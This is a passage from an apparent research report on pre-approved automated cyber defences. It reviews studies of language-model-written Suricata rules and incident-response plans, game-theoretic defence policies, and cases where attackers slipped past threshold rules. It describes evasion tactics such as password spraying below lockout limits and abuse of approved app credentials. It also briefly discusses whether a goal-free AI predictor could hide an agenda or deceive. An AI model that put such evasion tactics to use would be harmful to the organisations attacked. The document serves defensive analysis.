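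The argument doesn't fit security rules well, because one rule that the predictor rates too highly, copied to every computer in a firm, can be enough for a ruinous theft. A 1% chance of that single mistake can therefore mean a 1% chance of the theft, and the mistake requires no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data or too little computing power from the scope of their argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, also excludes one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

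Missing data and missing computing power would cause different failures. If criminals invent a technique that appears nowhere in the data, even the exact posterior may rate a useless rule highly. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 is closer to a failure from missing computing power. The programming error that the killswitch exposed had been in the company's code for years, so a Predictor with access to the code and enough computing power could in principle have worked out what would happen. Nobody can say whether a realistic amount of computing power would have been enough until somebody builds one.

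The press release also claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off, since the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is right, a Predictor without goals is not necessarily accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor which always returns the same number satisfies consequence invariance. Such a predictor would have no hidden agenda, but it would rate all 36 of the firm's candidates equally.

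## How well do today's language models write rules and response plans?

The published experiments use ordinary language models, not a Predictor of the kind LawZero proposes. They test whether software can write usable responses offline, but they can't show whether a Predictor writing those responses would be free of agency.

### Rules from recorded attacks

Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *RuleAutoPilot*, built a system that turns a recording of malware's network traffic into Suricata rules. They collected 1,296 recordings of malicious Windows programs from 192 families of related malware. Most of the recorded traffic is harmless, such as update checks and clock synchronisation. The system first filters out connections that resemble those of 981 harmless programs, which removes 88.8% of the harmless traffic and 2% of the connections that matter. A language model then writes rules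 from the rest.

Ordinary code then loads each rule in Suricata, replays the malware recording to see whether the rule fires, and replays recordings of harmless programs to see whether it stays silent. If a rule fails a check, the model gets the error and tries again, up to three times, and the system discards any rule that still fails. Rehman and colleagues switched the checks on one at a time, using gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

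| Checks in use | Rules that load | Rules that fire on the malware | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 72.1% | 0.091% |
| Loading | 85.2% | 71.5% | 0.091% |
| Loading and malware replay | 85.2% | 80.9% | 0.128% |
| All three | 85.3% | 81.1% | 0.006% |

Replaying the malware improved detection the most, but it also raised the number of false positives, probably because the easiest way to fix a rule that doesn't trigger is to loosen it. Replaying harmless traffic then removed nearly all the false positives.

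The 0.006% false-alarm rate is for the rules from one recording at a time. A company would run rules from many recordings together, and their false alarms would add up. With the rules from all 1,296 recordings, up to about 8% of harmless programs could set off at least one rule (1,296 × 0.006%).

Firing on the malware is also weak evidence that a rule works, since the rule may be matching a harmless connection that the malware happened to make. Rehman and colleagues therefore compared the alerts with those of Emerging Threats Open, a free collection of rules that security experts maintain. On average, the expert rules also flagged 51% of the connections that the generated rules flagged, and the generated rules flagged 68% of those that the expert rules flagged. The F1 score, which combines the two shares and is high only when both are high, was 0.54. It was 0.53 on the 1,116 recordings of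 malware that appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering published rules. The comparison is imperfect because it counts against a generated rule when it catches something the expert rules missed.

A rule can also fit one recording so closely that it misses other samples of the same malware. When Rehman and colleagues replayed other samples from the same family, the generated rules fired on 58% of them and the expert rules on 55%. The generated rules were less precise, but by this test they were no more closely fitted to one sample than the expert rules.

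The system did worst on attacks that are visible only as a pattern across many connections, which need a counting rule like Fail2ban's. In a smaller comparison, it wrote no rule for 42 of 200 recordings, and these failures were concentrated among such attacks.

In the same comparison, a fixed sequence of filtering, writing and checking scored higher at writing rules than two general-purpose AI agents, which choose their own steps. With gpt-oss-120b as the model in all three, the fixed sequence scored 0.524, OpenClaw 0.416 and Hermes Agent 0.400. OpenClaw also processed 37 times as much text as the fixed sequence. Switching to a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, raised the fixed sequence's score to 0.656, slightly above the 0.623 that the same model scored as an agent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

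Defenders need this kind of work. In December 2025, when researchers disclosed the React vulnerability that Cloudflare was responding to when its killswitch failed, defenders shared a recording of the attack and Suricata rules derived from it. Within five days of the disclosure, intruders were active on vulnerable servers. A company that can turn the recording into a tested rule within an hour can spend most of those five days trying the rule out without blocking traffic.

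### Rules that pass the wrong test

Other studies get similar detection rates and differ mainly in what they test. The method in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) produced Suricata rules for 81.5% of attack instances. The rules caught all the attacks they were written for, but the test used the same attack data the model had worked from. The results therefore show how often the method can write a working rule, but not how well that rule would detect a new version of the attack.

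The reported false-positive rate on traffic from internet-connected devices was 0.0%, which could be any rate below 0.05% rounded to one decimal place. At 0.05%, the invented network from earlier in this report, with a million events a day, would have 500 false alarms a day.

In the same comparison, an earlier system called *GRIDAI* (2025) caught a competitive share of attacks but raised many more false alarms, because its rules often matched broad patterns. Its instructions to the model help explain this, since they recommend searching for short pieces of text so that a rule applies in more situations. They also tell the model to avoid overly broad rules, but the two checks they have it run, that the rule loads and that it fires on the attack, would not reveal whether a rule is too broad.

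Benchmarks can reward the same mistake. *GenTI* (2026), a benchmark for model-written rules, has a security score that weights detection and false positives equally. A rule that catches every attack but fires on 1% of harmless events therefore scores higher than one that catches 95% of attacks and raises no false alarms. On the invented network, the higher-scoring rule would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Equal weights may suit a test of writing ability, but such a score is not a sound basis for approving automatic blocking.

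For *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked people who write such rules for a living to judge rules written by language models. They approached 137 specialists, received 17 responses and analysed the 10 from the most experienced. The models were given descriptions of vulnerabilities and, where available, code that exploits them. Software checked only that the rules loaded, and the experts assessed everything else. Models with at least 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) consistently wrote rules that loaded, while models with 4 billion or fewer were largely useless. But the experts judged the rules only partly fit for use. Many weren't specific enough, and in 12% of cases the logic was wrong, so the rule loaded but checked for something that didn't correspond to the attack.

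Ten specialists are a small group, but the result fits the table above, where getting rules to load did little for detection. Working from a description instead of a recording lets a company have a rule before anybody exploits the vulnerability. The company then has no attack to replay to test the rule, unless somebody runs the exploit code in a test network.

### Plans with several steps

A response to a serious intrusion needs several actions in a sensible order, while a blocking rule has only one. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, to write response plans. They used 68,000 examples of incidents and correct responses. They made 500 of these by attacking their own test network and choosing the responses by hand. Larger models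 from Google and OpenAI generated the rest in the same style.

Before the trained model processes the logs of a new incident, the software looks up any vulnerability numbers in them and adds the information it finds. With this information, the model can suggest the specific fix for a vulnerability discovered after its training, where it might otherwise suggest only isolating the machine.

The software then builds the plan one action at a time. It keeps track of six yes-or-no facts about the recovery: whether the attack has stopped spreading, whether its extent is known, whether the evidence is safe, whether the intruder is out, whether the same attack could work again, and whether services are running. At each step, the model proposes three actions. For each one, the same model imagines the rest of the recovery three times and counts the actions needed until all six facts are as they should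 be. In symbols, the estimate for action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = 1 + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s′*),

where *p* is the model's probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *J* is the predicted number of further actions from there. The software picks the action with the smallest *Q*. If blocking one address leaves an estimated nine actions and isolating the server leaves seven, it isolates the server.

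This should weed out what the paper calls hallucinated actions, which don't help recovery, such as patching a vulnerability the server doesn't have. But the same model both proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so if it misreads the log, it may propose the useless patch and then predict that the patch will work.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, added a way for the software to reject all three candidates. It compares the predicted numbers of remaining actions, *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, and calculates their consistency,

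λ = exp(−0.9 × *V*),

where *V* is the variance of the three predictions. If λ is 0.9 or less, the software takes none of the actions. It gets outside feedback on the one it would have picked, either from an expert or by trying it in a digital twin (a working copy of the network). It then adds the feedback to the model's instructions and asks for three new candidates.

The threshold is so strict that whole-number predictions have to be identical to pass. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 actions give a consistency of 0.55, and 11, 11 and 12 give 0.82, so the software rejects both. Three useless actions would still pass if the model predicted the same number for each.

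### How good the plans were

Both papers used log data from the same 25 incidents in four public datasets, including ransomware, traffic floods and break-ins through known vulnerabilities. They measured performance by "recovery time", which is a count of actions rather than elapsed time. In the 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues, an action with unnecessary steps counts double.

The 2025 method needed 13.46 actions on average and the 2026 method needed 12.02. The best of three much larger general models, Google's Gemini 2.5, needed 16.21, while OpenAI's o3 and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 needed about 17. The headline gains of 22% and 30% are relative to o3, and they shrink to 17% and 26% relative to Gemini. All three larger models date from 2025, and newer ones might close the gap.

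In 2025, 3.0% of the small model's plans failed altogether, compared with 3.3% of Gemini's. On one dataset, o3 needed slightly fewer actions than the small model. Most of the small model's success came from its special training and the look-ahead. It needed 25.68 actions without the training and 20.87 without the look-ahead. Leaving out the vulnerability lookup added only about one action.

In the 2026 experiment, the software asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or wouldn't work. Hammar and colleagues describe no such feedback for the large models, which may explain part of the gap.

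Nobody carried out these plans against the attacks in the datasets. The datasets contain no responses, so the researchers wrote the correct ones themselves and scored the models' plans against them. A plan could score well and still fail, for example because a command takes ten minutes to work. The 2025 method did about as well as a reinforcement-learning program in two simulated incidents, but a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of.

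The model also writes its plans only once an incident is under way, working from the logs, and its output goes to a person. Hammar and colleagues say that in most cases a person should validate the actions before anybody executes them. To prepare responses it could authorize in advance, a company would have to invent incidents, collect the model's plans for them and add triggers, which neither paper attempts.

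One of their sample incidents shows how much of a plan could then run automatically. Ransomware on a server is contacting the attackers, and the reference plan has six actions. Software could do the first, disconnecting the server and blocking the attackers' address, within a second. The other five are to search for further infected machines, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, replace the outdated version of Windows, and restore the data from a backup. Most of these take hours, and few organisations would pre-approve wiping a server.

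### What the guarantees are worth

Both papers prove limits on hallucinated actions. The 2025 theorem covers the case where at least one candidate is useful. The look-ahead is then certain to pick a useful one if

δ > 2η × *J* × (*J̃* + 1),

where δ is the smallest number of actions that a useful step saves, η is the total error in the model's predictions of what happens next, and *J* and *J̃* are the longest real and predicted recovery times. With recoveries of 13 actions and a useful step that saves one, η would have to be below 1/364. In other words, the errors in the model's probabilities for the next state could add up to no more than 0.3 percentage points. No language model is likely to be that accurate about a network it knows from a few pages of logs. In the experiment, hallucinations became rarer more slowly than the theory predicts as the number of candidates grew, and Hammar and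 colleagues conclude that their conditions weren't fully met.

If a proposed action is useless with probability *h*, the chance that all *N* candidates are useless is *h*ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over incidents. Suppose a model completely misreads one log in ten and reads the others perfectly. With *h* at 10%, the formula gives a 0.1% chance that three candidates are all useless, but the real chance is 10%. Estimating *h* is also hard. The paper uses 30 sampled actions, and at its 99% confidence level the true rate could be 28 percentage points above the observed one.

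The 2026 guarantee requires weaker assumptions. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the software would have picked a useless action and measured how consistent the candidates were in each. To limit the risk to 5%, the method sets the threshold at the 96th-lowest of those 100 values. A new case with a useless action then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the 100, which an attack of a new kind would not.

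The 5% is the chance that a bad set of candidates gets through, not the share of bad actions among those approved. Suppose good sets pass 60% of the time. If 30% of all sets are bad, about 3% of the approved actions will be useless. If the incident is unfamiliar and 80% of the sets are bad, 25% will be. Each round of feedback also gives the model another chance to get a bad set through.

The rejection step still helped in the experiment. Removing it raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The step also suits offline work, where a team has time to wait for each round of feedback.

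### The same question, worded differently

Sleeba and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, examine AI advice for police officers who arrive first after a cyberattack. The paper is mostly a survey of earlier work, with one small test in which they asked DeepSeek five versions of the question whether to turn off a computer that may have ransomware. Three answers recommended turning it off, and two warned against it. Sleeba and Nath consider the warning correct, because turning off the computer erases its memory, which may hold the encryption keys. They publish five sample answers and no scores, so the test shows that the advice can be inconsistent, but not how often.

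Sleeba and Nath found official advice to shut down a computer infected with ransomware at once so that the ransomware can't spread, and other advice to disconnect it from the network first. A model trained on both may repeat either one, depending on how the question is worded.

When responses are pre-authorized, a model's sensitivity to wording matters during drafting rather than during the incident, because the wording of the author's prompt may have determined what the playbook does. The author can ask the question in several ways and compare the answers, which takes minutes. If the answers disagree, somebody who knows the subject should decide.

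Language models could also help convert existing playbooks. Most of these are Word documents, PDFs or internal web pages, which SOAR software can't run, and Sleeba and Nath note that converting them by hand is slow and expensive. They cite a 2025 study by Gurabi and colleagues on using language models to convert such playbooks to the CACAO format. Converting a playbook is easier than writing a new one, because people have already agreed on the content and can compare the two versions. The reviewer should look especially for things the original left to common sense, such as what happens if nobody answers the phone.

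### Which mistakes testing can catch

| Mistake | Test that can catch it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword or command that doesn't exist | Load the rule, or run the playbook in a test network | A real command aimed at the wrong machine |
| A rule fitted to one sample | Replay other samples of the same malware | Versions that nobody has recorded |
| A rule that is too broad | Replay harmless traffic, then run the rule without blocking on the company's own network | Legitimate work that happens once a year |
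| A rule with the wrong logic | Replay the attack, and have an expert read the rule | Errors that the replayed attack doesn't bring out |
| A plan that nobody has run | Rehearse it in a copy of the network | Effects on systems missing from the copy |

Invented commands are the easiest mistakes to catch in a detection rule, because Suricata won't load a rule that contains one. Repairing the command can hide a worse mistake, though. In the experiment by Rehman and colleagues, 25 rules loaded after the system replaced a faulty keyword, but they still searched the wrong part of the traffic. Replaying traffic exposed the mistake because the rules never fired.

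Response plans written in plain sentences have no such filter. Sleeba and Nath give the example of a command that names the wrong disk partition, which could permanently destroy evidence. Because the command is valid, only a careful reading or a rehearsal would reveal the mistake, and the rehearsal would have to run on a copy of the system with the same disk layout.

Tests against harmless traffic are reliable only if that traffic resembles what the rule will meet in use. The harmless recordings in the *RuleAutoPilot* experiment came from single programs running in a sandbox. An office network also has backups, video calls, old printers and unusual staff activity at the end of the financial year. Even if a rule passes the laboratory test, the company therefore still has to run its own trial without blocking, as Scarfone and Mell recommend.

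Somebody also has to read the rules. Di Filippo and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier systems for writing rules with language models and found that ten had no way to take human feedback. The specialists in their study saw the models as help with drafting and checking, not as independent authors. In the *RuleAutoPilot* experiment, about 2,200 rules passed all three checks, some after repairs. Reading them would take one reviewer more than 180 hours at five minutes per rule.

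## Can a policy fixed in advance hold against an attacker who adapts, in theory?

Replaying recorded attacks tests a rule only against attackers who behave as they did before. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions between parties whose interests conflict, shows that if the designer knows every possible move and the loss each one causes, some fixed policy limits the average loss even against an attacker who has read it. Real networks rarely meet those conditions in full, so it matters how the guarantee fails.

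### Two routes and a die

Suppose two routes lead into a company's network and the security team can inspect only one each day. An attacker tries one route a day. Inspecting a route stops an attack on it, while the company loses 10 from a missed attack on route A and 5 from one on route B.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect A | 0 | 5 |
| Inspect B | 10 | 0 |

If the team always inspects A, the attacker notices, uses B and costs the company 5 every day. If it always inspects B, the attacker uses A and costs the company 10 a day. If the team instead rolls a die each morning, inspecting A on a one to four and B on a five or six, an attack on A gets through a third of the time and an attack on B two thirds of the time. Either attack then costs 10/3 on average, or about 3.33. That average stays the same even if the attacker reads the team's instructions, switches routes every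 day or waits a month.

If *p* is the probability of inspecting A, the average loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 5*p* from an attack on B. An attacker who knows *p* will choose the target with the larger average loss, so the team should make that loss as small as possible by setting *p* = 2/3, where the two are equal. Tossing a coin would be no better than always inspecting A, because the attacker could still cause an average loss of 5 by attacking A instead of B.

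John von Neumann proved the general result in 1928. In a game between two parties where one side's loss is the other's gain and each has a finite number of options,

minₚ maxₐ *L*(*p*, *a*) = maxₐ minₚ *L*(*p*, *a*).

Here *p* is the defender's set of probabilities, *a* is the attacker's, and *L* is the average loss. On the left, the defender chooses first and the attacker replies knowing *p*. On the right, the order is reversed. Since the two sides are equal, a defender who has found the best probabilities loses nothing by publishing them. In the route game both sides equal 10/3, and the attacker's best plan is to use route A one day in three.

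This works even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they can't see the roll. An attacker who could see it would always take the uninspected route, and the company would lose 6.67 on average, more than if it had inspected A every day. The limit also applies only to the average loss. A company that could not survive a single loss of 10 might sensibly inspect A every day, because it would then never lose more than 5 in a day. The die is useful only because the team can't inspect both routes at once, so it wouldn't help a firewall that checks every connection.

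### Replies written beforehand

Most intrusions take several steps, so a policy has to specify a response to each one. The session rule discussed earlier for the law firm is one such response, and the firm could have written it weeks ahead without knowing whether anyone would ever trigger it.

Von Neumann's theorem also covers games with many steps. The designer can list every complete policy, with a reply to every possible history, as a single option for the defender, and every complete attack plan, such as "try file transfer, and if that fails, try cloud storage", as a single option for the attacker. Both lists are enormous, but they are finite if the number of steps and moves is finite. An attacker who changes method halfway through is following one of the listed plans, so the limit on the loss already allows for it. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who has memorised the right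 reply to every position never loses, however the opponent plays.

### Deciding when to act

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, treat intrusion defence as a problem of timing in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021). Optimal stopping is the theory of when to take a major step, such as selling a house, while information is still coming in.

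Their model runs in steps of 30 seconds. At each step the network is in one of three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, or the end of the episode. The defender can't see the state, only the numbers of severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts. At each step the defender either waits or takes the next of three actions, which come in a fixed order: revoke all users' certificates (the digital credentials they log in with), block the addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, and block all access from outside. The defender earns points for normal service and loses points for as long as an intrusion goes on.

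From everything seen so far, the defender calculates *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Hammar and Stadler assume a 1% chance that an intrusion starts at each step, so before the new alerts arrive, *b* rises to *m* = *b* + 0.01(1 − *b*). The alerts then change it to

*b′* = *f*₁*m* / (*f*₁*m* + *f*₀(1 − *m*)),

where *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the probabilities of seeing those alerts with and without an intrusion. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a burst of alerts occurs in 50% of steps during an intrusion and in 5% of other steps.

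| Step | What the defender sees | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burst | 9% |
| 2 | Burst | 53% |
| 3 | No burst | 38% |
| 4 | Burst | 86% |

If the policy is to act at 70%, the software acts at step 4, two minutes after the start. One or two bursts are not enough to trigger it. Fail2ban's count of wrong passwords works in a similar way, but a quiet period lowers that count only once old failures drop out of the ten-minute window.

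The best policy in this model has a very simple form. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that with one available action, some best policy acts exactly when *b* reaches a fixed threshold. Hammar and Stadler extended the result to several actions, provided that higher alert counts always make an intrusion more likely. If τₗ is the threshold with *l* actions left, then

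τ₁ ≥ τ₂ ≥ … ≥ τ_L,

where *L* is the number of actions at the start. The defender therefore needs the least certainty to revoke certificates and the most to cut off everybody outside. This is the same pattern as the tiers of approval described earlier, except that these thresholds also take into account what the defender could learn by waiting another 30 seconds.

A complete policy with three actions is therefore three numbers, which a manager can read and approve. Hammar and Stadler found these numbers by simulating 10,000 episodes for each of three types of attacker, which took about four hours. They then tested the policies on a working copy of a network with 31 devices. The policies prevented nearly all the intrusions and earned clearly more points than Snort, a free IPS similar to Suricata. They were more likely to act too early against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked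 mostly like ordinary traffic. But all three attackers followed a script whatever the defender did, so the experiment could not show whether the policies would hold against an attacker who adapts.

### An attacker who learns

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, let the attacker choose when to start and stop the intrusion. The attacker sees the alerts and the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only the alerts. The defender now has seven actions, the last of which is again to block all outside access.

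They computed the policies by self-play. In each round, each side learns the best reply to the mixture of the other's strategies so far and adds that reply to its own mixture. They then estimated how much the two sides could still gain by changing strategy. The gains became small after about 100 rounds, so the defender's policy was close to the best possible one in the model. Like the die in the route game, this policy is random. It acts more often as *b* rises, with no exact threshold that the attacker could stay just below.

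Snort and a rule that acts on any alert both did worse as the attacker learned. The average intrusion lasted two steps against the learned policy and three against Snort, a difference of about 30 seconds. Intrusions lasted almost no time under the rule that acts on any alert, because it usually used up all seven actions, including cutting off the customers, before an attack began.

Hammar and Stadler conclude that their results suggest limits to static defences such as Snort, but their learned policy is also static once training ends. Its advantage comes from training against an attacker who was learning to beat it, and from calculating *b* using the whole history. A fixed policy can therefore hold up well against this kind of adaptation. The adaptation is narrow, however, since the attacker chooses only two moments in time and otherwise picks commands at random from a list.

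### Announcing the policy

Von Neumann's theorem applies when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. But a thief may get little for data whose loss ruins a company, and a defender who knows what the thief wants can then do better than the theorem's limit. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and Hansen, 2015) describes games, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower then picks the best reply. The leader can often do better by committing first than in the ordinary equilibrium, where neither side does.

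Suppose the thief earns 4 from either route, while the company still loses 10 on A and 5 on B. The company announces that it will inspect A on 51% of days and B on the rest. The thief can expect 1.96 from A and 2.04 from B, so he chooses B, and the company loses 2.55 on average instead of 3.33. The thief gains only 0.08 by choosing B, but that is enough to steer him to the route where the company loses less.

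Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006) how to find such a policy efficiently when there are two players. For each possible attacker reply, the designer finds the probabilities that minimize the defender's loss while making that reply the attacker's best, then picks the solution with the smallest loss. In the example, the company loses at least 5 if it makes the thief choose A and about 2.5 if it makes the thief choose B.

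In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began to randomize its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with software based on Stackelberg games, and US air marshals later used a similar program to choose which flights to guard. Bošanský and colleagues point out that somebody first has to estimate the payoffs, such as an attacker's reward for destroying a section of an airport. Attacks on airports are so rare that counting them can't show whether the schedules work.

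### Moves that nobody listed

If the first game also had a route C, worth 20 to the attacker and unknown to the designer, the team would still roll its die, and the company would lose 20 every time to an attacker who found C. No choice of odds for A and B would help. If the designer had known about C, the team could have inspected C two days in three and A on the others, for an average loss of 6.67. It would never have inspected B, where the loss is only 5, because that would take inspections away from A and C.

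The theorem is still true, but it applies only to the game the designer wrote down. At the law firm, the move to Google Drive was a route C, an option the firewall's rules did not account for.

Some policies protect against moves nobody thought of. Suricata's firewall mode, for example, would close route C as long as C passes through the firewall. In the stopping model, blocking all outside access interrupts any intrusion that depends on that access, whatever technique the intruder uses. These broad actions are also the most disruptive, and they don't work against an intruder who has another way in or who uses something the company permits.

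### Wrong payoffs

Misjudging the cost of an attack does less damage than overlooking a route. Suppose a missed attack on B really costs 15, but the team set its inspection odds assuming a cost of 5. Those odds let two thirds of attacks on B through, so the average loss per attack is two thirds of the real cost, or 10. With the correct figure, the team would have inspected A on 40% of days and kept the average loss to 6.

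A policy that relies on the thief's preferences is more fragile. If the thief earns 5 from A instead of 4, the announced 51% makes A worth 2.45 to the thief and B only 2.04. The thief chooses A, and the company loses 4.90 on average instead of 2.55. The original die keeps the average loss to 3.33 because it doesn't depend on what the thief wants. A company that knows little about its attackers should prefer the die.

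*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers attackers who behave as if they had different preferences in order to mislead a defender who learns by watching them. A thief who prefers A could attack B for months, wait for the company to move its inspections there, and then use A.

### Alerts that the attacker can shape

In both of Hammar and Stadler's models, the alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so the attacker can't use a quieter method to lower *b* or make extra noise to raise it.

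A real attacker can do both. In the example with bursts, every step without a burst nearly halves the odds of an intrusion, which cancels the 1% that the model adds. Against an intruder who never causes a burst, *b* stays at about 1% indefinitely, and a policy with a 70% threshold never acts. If the intruder switches off a sensor, alerts may even fall below their normal level. Fewer alerts would then indicate an intrusion, which violates the condition behind the theorem for several actions.

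An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can instead run noisy scans for 90 seconds. Three bursts in a row raise *b* to 92%, which makes the defence revoke everybody's certificates.

The designer can restore the guarantee by adding these choices to the attacker's list of moves. The limit on the loss then rises, because the defender learns less from the alerts. It helps to watch for actions the attacker can't avoid. For instance, an attacker who copies 50,000 files has to move a lot of data, though a patient one can spread the copying over weeks.

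### Too many histories

Even when the model is right, computing the best policy may take too long. The alert score in Hammar and Stadler's 2023 model has 9,000 possible values per step, so five minutes of observations allow about 3 × 10³⁹ histories. The defender only has to know whether an intrusion is under way, so a single probability can summarize any of these histories. If the defender also has to know which of 64 servers the intruder controls, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible states, and the defender needs a probability for each.

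Hammar and Stadler note that solving such problems exactly is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works. In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) modelled a service that runs on several identical servers, where the policy decides which to restart from a clean copy. They found that an exact solution was impractical for more than two servers.

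One remedy is to group similar situations and solve the smaller problem that results. The policy then depends on which zones of the network contain a server the intruder controls, rather than on which individual servers the intruder controls. This keeps the calculation manageable as the network grows. In a case with four servers, grouping them into two zones made the result less than 6% worse than keeping them separate.

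Hammar and colleagues also prove that if the true costs of any two situations in the same group differ by at most ε, the estimated cost is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ). Here γ is the weight of each step's costs relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100ε, so the proof gives little assurance unless the groups are very fine.

### Updating during the attack

Designers can also compute a policy in advance and improve it while it runs. Hammar and colleagues do this with a technique called rollout. At each step, the software looks ahead much like the language-model planner in the previous section, but assumes that the prepared policy takes over after the next action.

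If the simulation estimates the prepared policy's performance exactly, rollout never does worse than that policy. In simulations with four servers it did better, and in some cases much better. The software adapts to a change within seconds on ordinary hardware, whereas methods based on neural networks need long retraining.

Part of this gain comes from repairing a rough starting policy, and the rest comes from using a newer model, for example after somebody discovers a vulnerability. Rollout cannot improve on a policy that is already the best one for its model, so we can infer little from the gain about how a well-computed fixed policy would compare. The software also depends on the newer model being right. Hammar and colleagues assume that the attacker's strategy is fixed in the model, so if the attacker changes strategy, somebody or something has to update the model before rollout can respond.

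Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to automate that update in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. They illustrate the problem with NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first mistook it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. NotPetya's purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

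In Hammar and colleagues' method, the defender starts with a set of possible models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as alerts arrive. It then draws a model according to these probabilities and uses rollout to choose actions as if that model were true. They tested the method on a simulated company network with 64 virtual servers and ten types of attack. The method adapted as the network traffic changed, blocked a larger share of attack attempts than Snort, and let more customer requests through.

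They also prove that, if the network stops changing, the probabilities settle on the models that fit the alerts best, even if the true model is not among them. If no model in the set includes route C, the defender ends up with the best-fitting model without it and may keep inspecting A and B. The proof also requires every alert that occurs to be possible under at least one model, because otherwise the software would divide zero by zero. Learning during the attack therefore helps with wrong odds and changing traffic, but much less with moves that nobody anticipated.

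It also changes what the company has approved. Software that learns in this way is an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues, even if it can only restart servers. To keep people approving the policy, a company could update the model after each incident, retrain the thresholds overnight, and have somebody check the new numbers in the morning. That would be quick enough for criminals who change their methods over weeks, but an attacker who finds a new method at midnight would face the old thresholds until the morning.

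## How do real attackers get around fixed rules?

A fixed policy fails against moves that its designers left out, and attackers tend to look for these gaps in the same ways. They stay below a rule's threshold, use something the rule permits, send traffic that the defence and the target interpret differently, or deliberately trigger the rule to harm its owner. People used all of these methods long before AI agents existed, and agents mostly make the search for gaps faster.

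### Staying below the threshold

Under Fail2ban's default settings, an attacker who makes four attempts every ten minutes, one short of the limit, never triggers a ban. That allows 576 attempts a day from each address, about a fifth fewer than if the attacker triggered each ban and waited it out. With 1,000 addresses, the attacker can make 576,000 attempts a day on a single account.

Counting failures per account, whatever address they come from, closes that gap. But the attacker can then try a few common passwords on every account in the company, which is called password spraying. Four attempts every ten minutes on each of 2,000 accounts add up to more than a million a day, and no account reaches five failures. Counting per account also lets anyone lock out a real user by typing five wrong passwords under that user's name.

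In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had guessed the password of an old test account two months earlier. The group had tried only a few passwords on a few accounts, from many home internet connections, to avoid triggering a lockout. It then used the account to reach the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. A lower lockout threshold would probably only have made the group guess more slowly. The account had no second login factor, such as a code from a phone, which would have stopped the group from logging in with the password alone.

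Threshold rules still work against attackers who ignore them. Between 10 and 14 October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state sprayed passwords at 327 accounts in eight organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones. Lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts.

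### Using what the rule permits

Storm-0940 did much better with credentials it didn't have to guess. ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service providers, runs a backup application that customers allow into their Microsoft 365 accounts. The group obtained the application's credentials (nobody has published how) and used them to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, each of which is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. Because an application signs in without a user, there were no wrong passwords to count and no user to prompt for a code.

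IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft treats the password spraying and the abuse of the application as separate activities, linked by technical traces. Nothing published shows that the attacker turned to the application because a lockout had stopped the password spraying.

CrowdStrike reports that 82% of detections involved no malware, which reflects the same preference for real accounts and approved connections. Each of these cases set off some alarm, so intruders who use no malware can still be detected. The figure doesn't measure how many intrusions got past the rules.

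ConnectWise's customers could see the attack in what the application did after signing in. In one tenant, the security company Huntress saw the application give itself the top administrator role. A backup program has almost no legitimate reason to do this, so it would be a good trigger for a rule. The sign-ins also followed an odd pattern, going through tenants in sorted order a few seconds apart, but only somebody with a view of many tenants could see it. Each customer saw only a sign-in or two from an application it had approved. If a customer's rule disabled the application, a false alarm would also stop its backups.

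### Two readings of the same traffic

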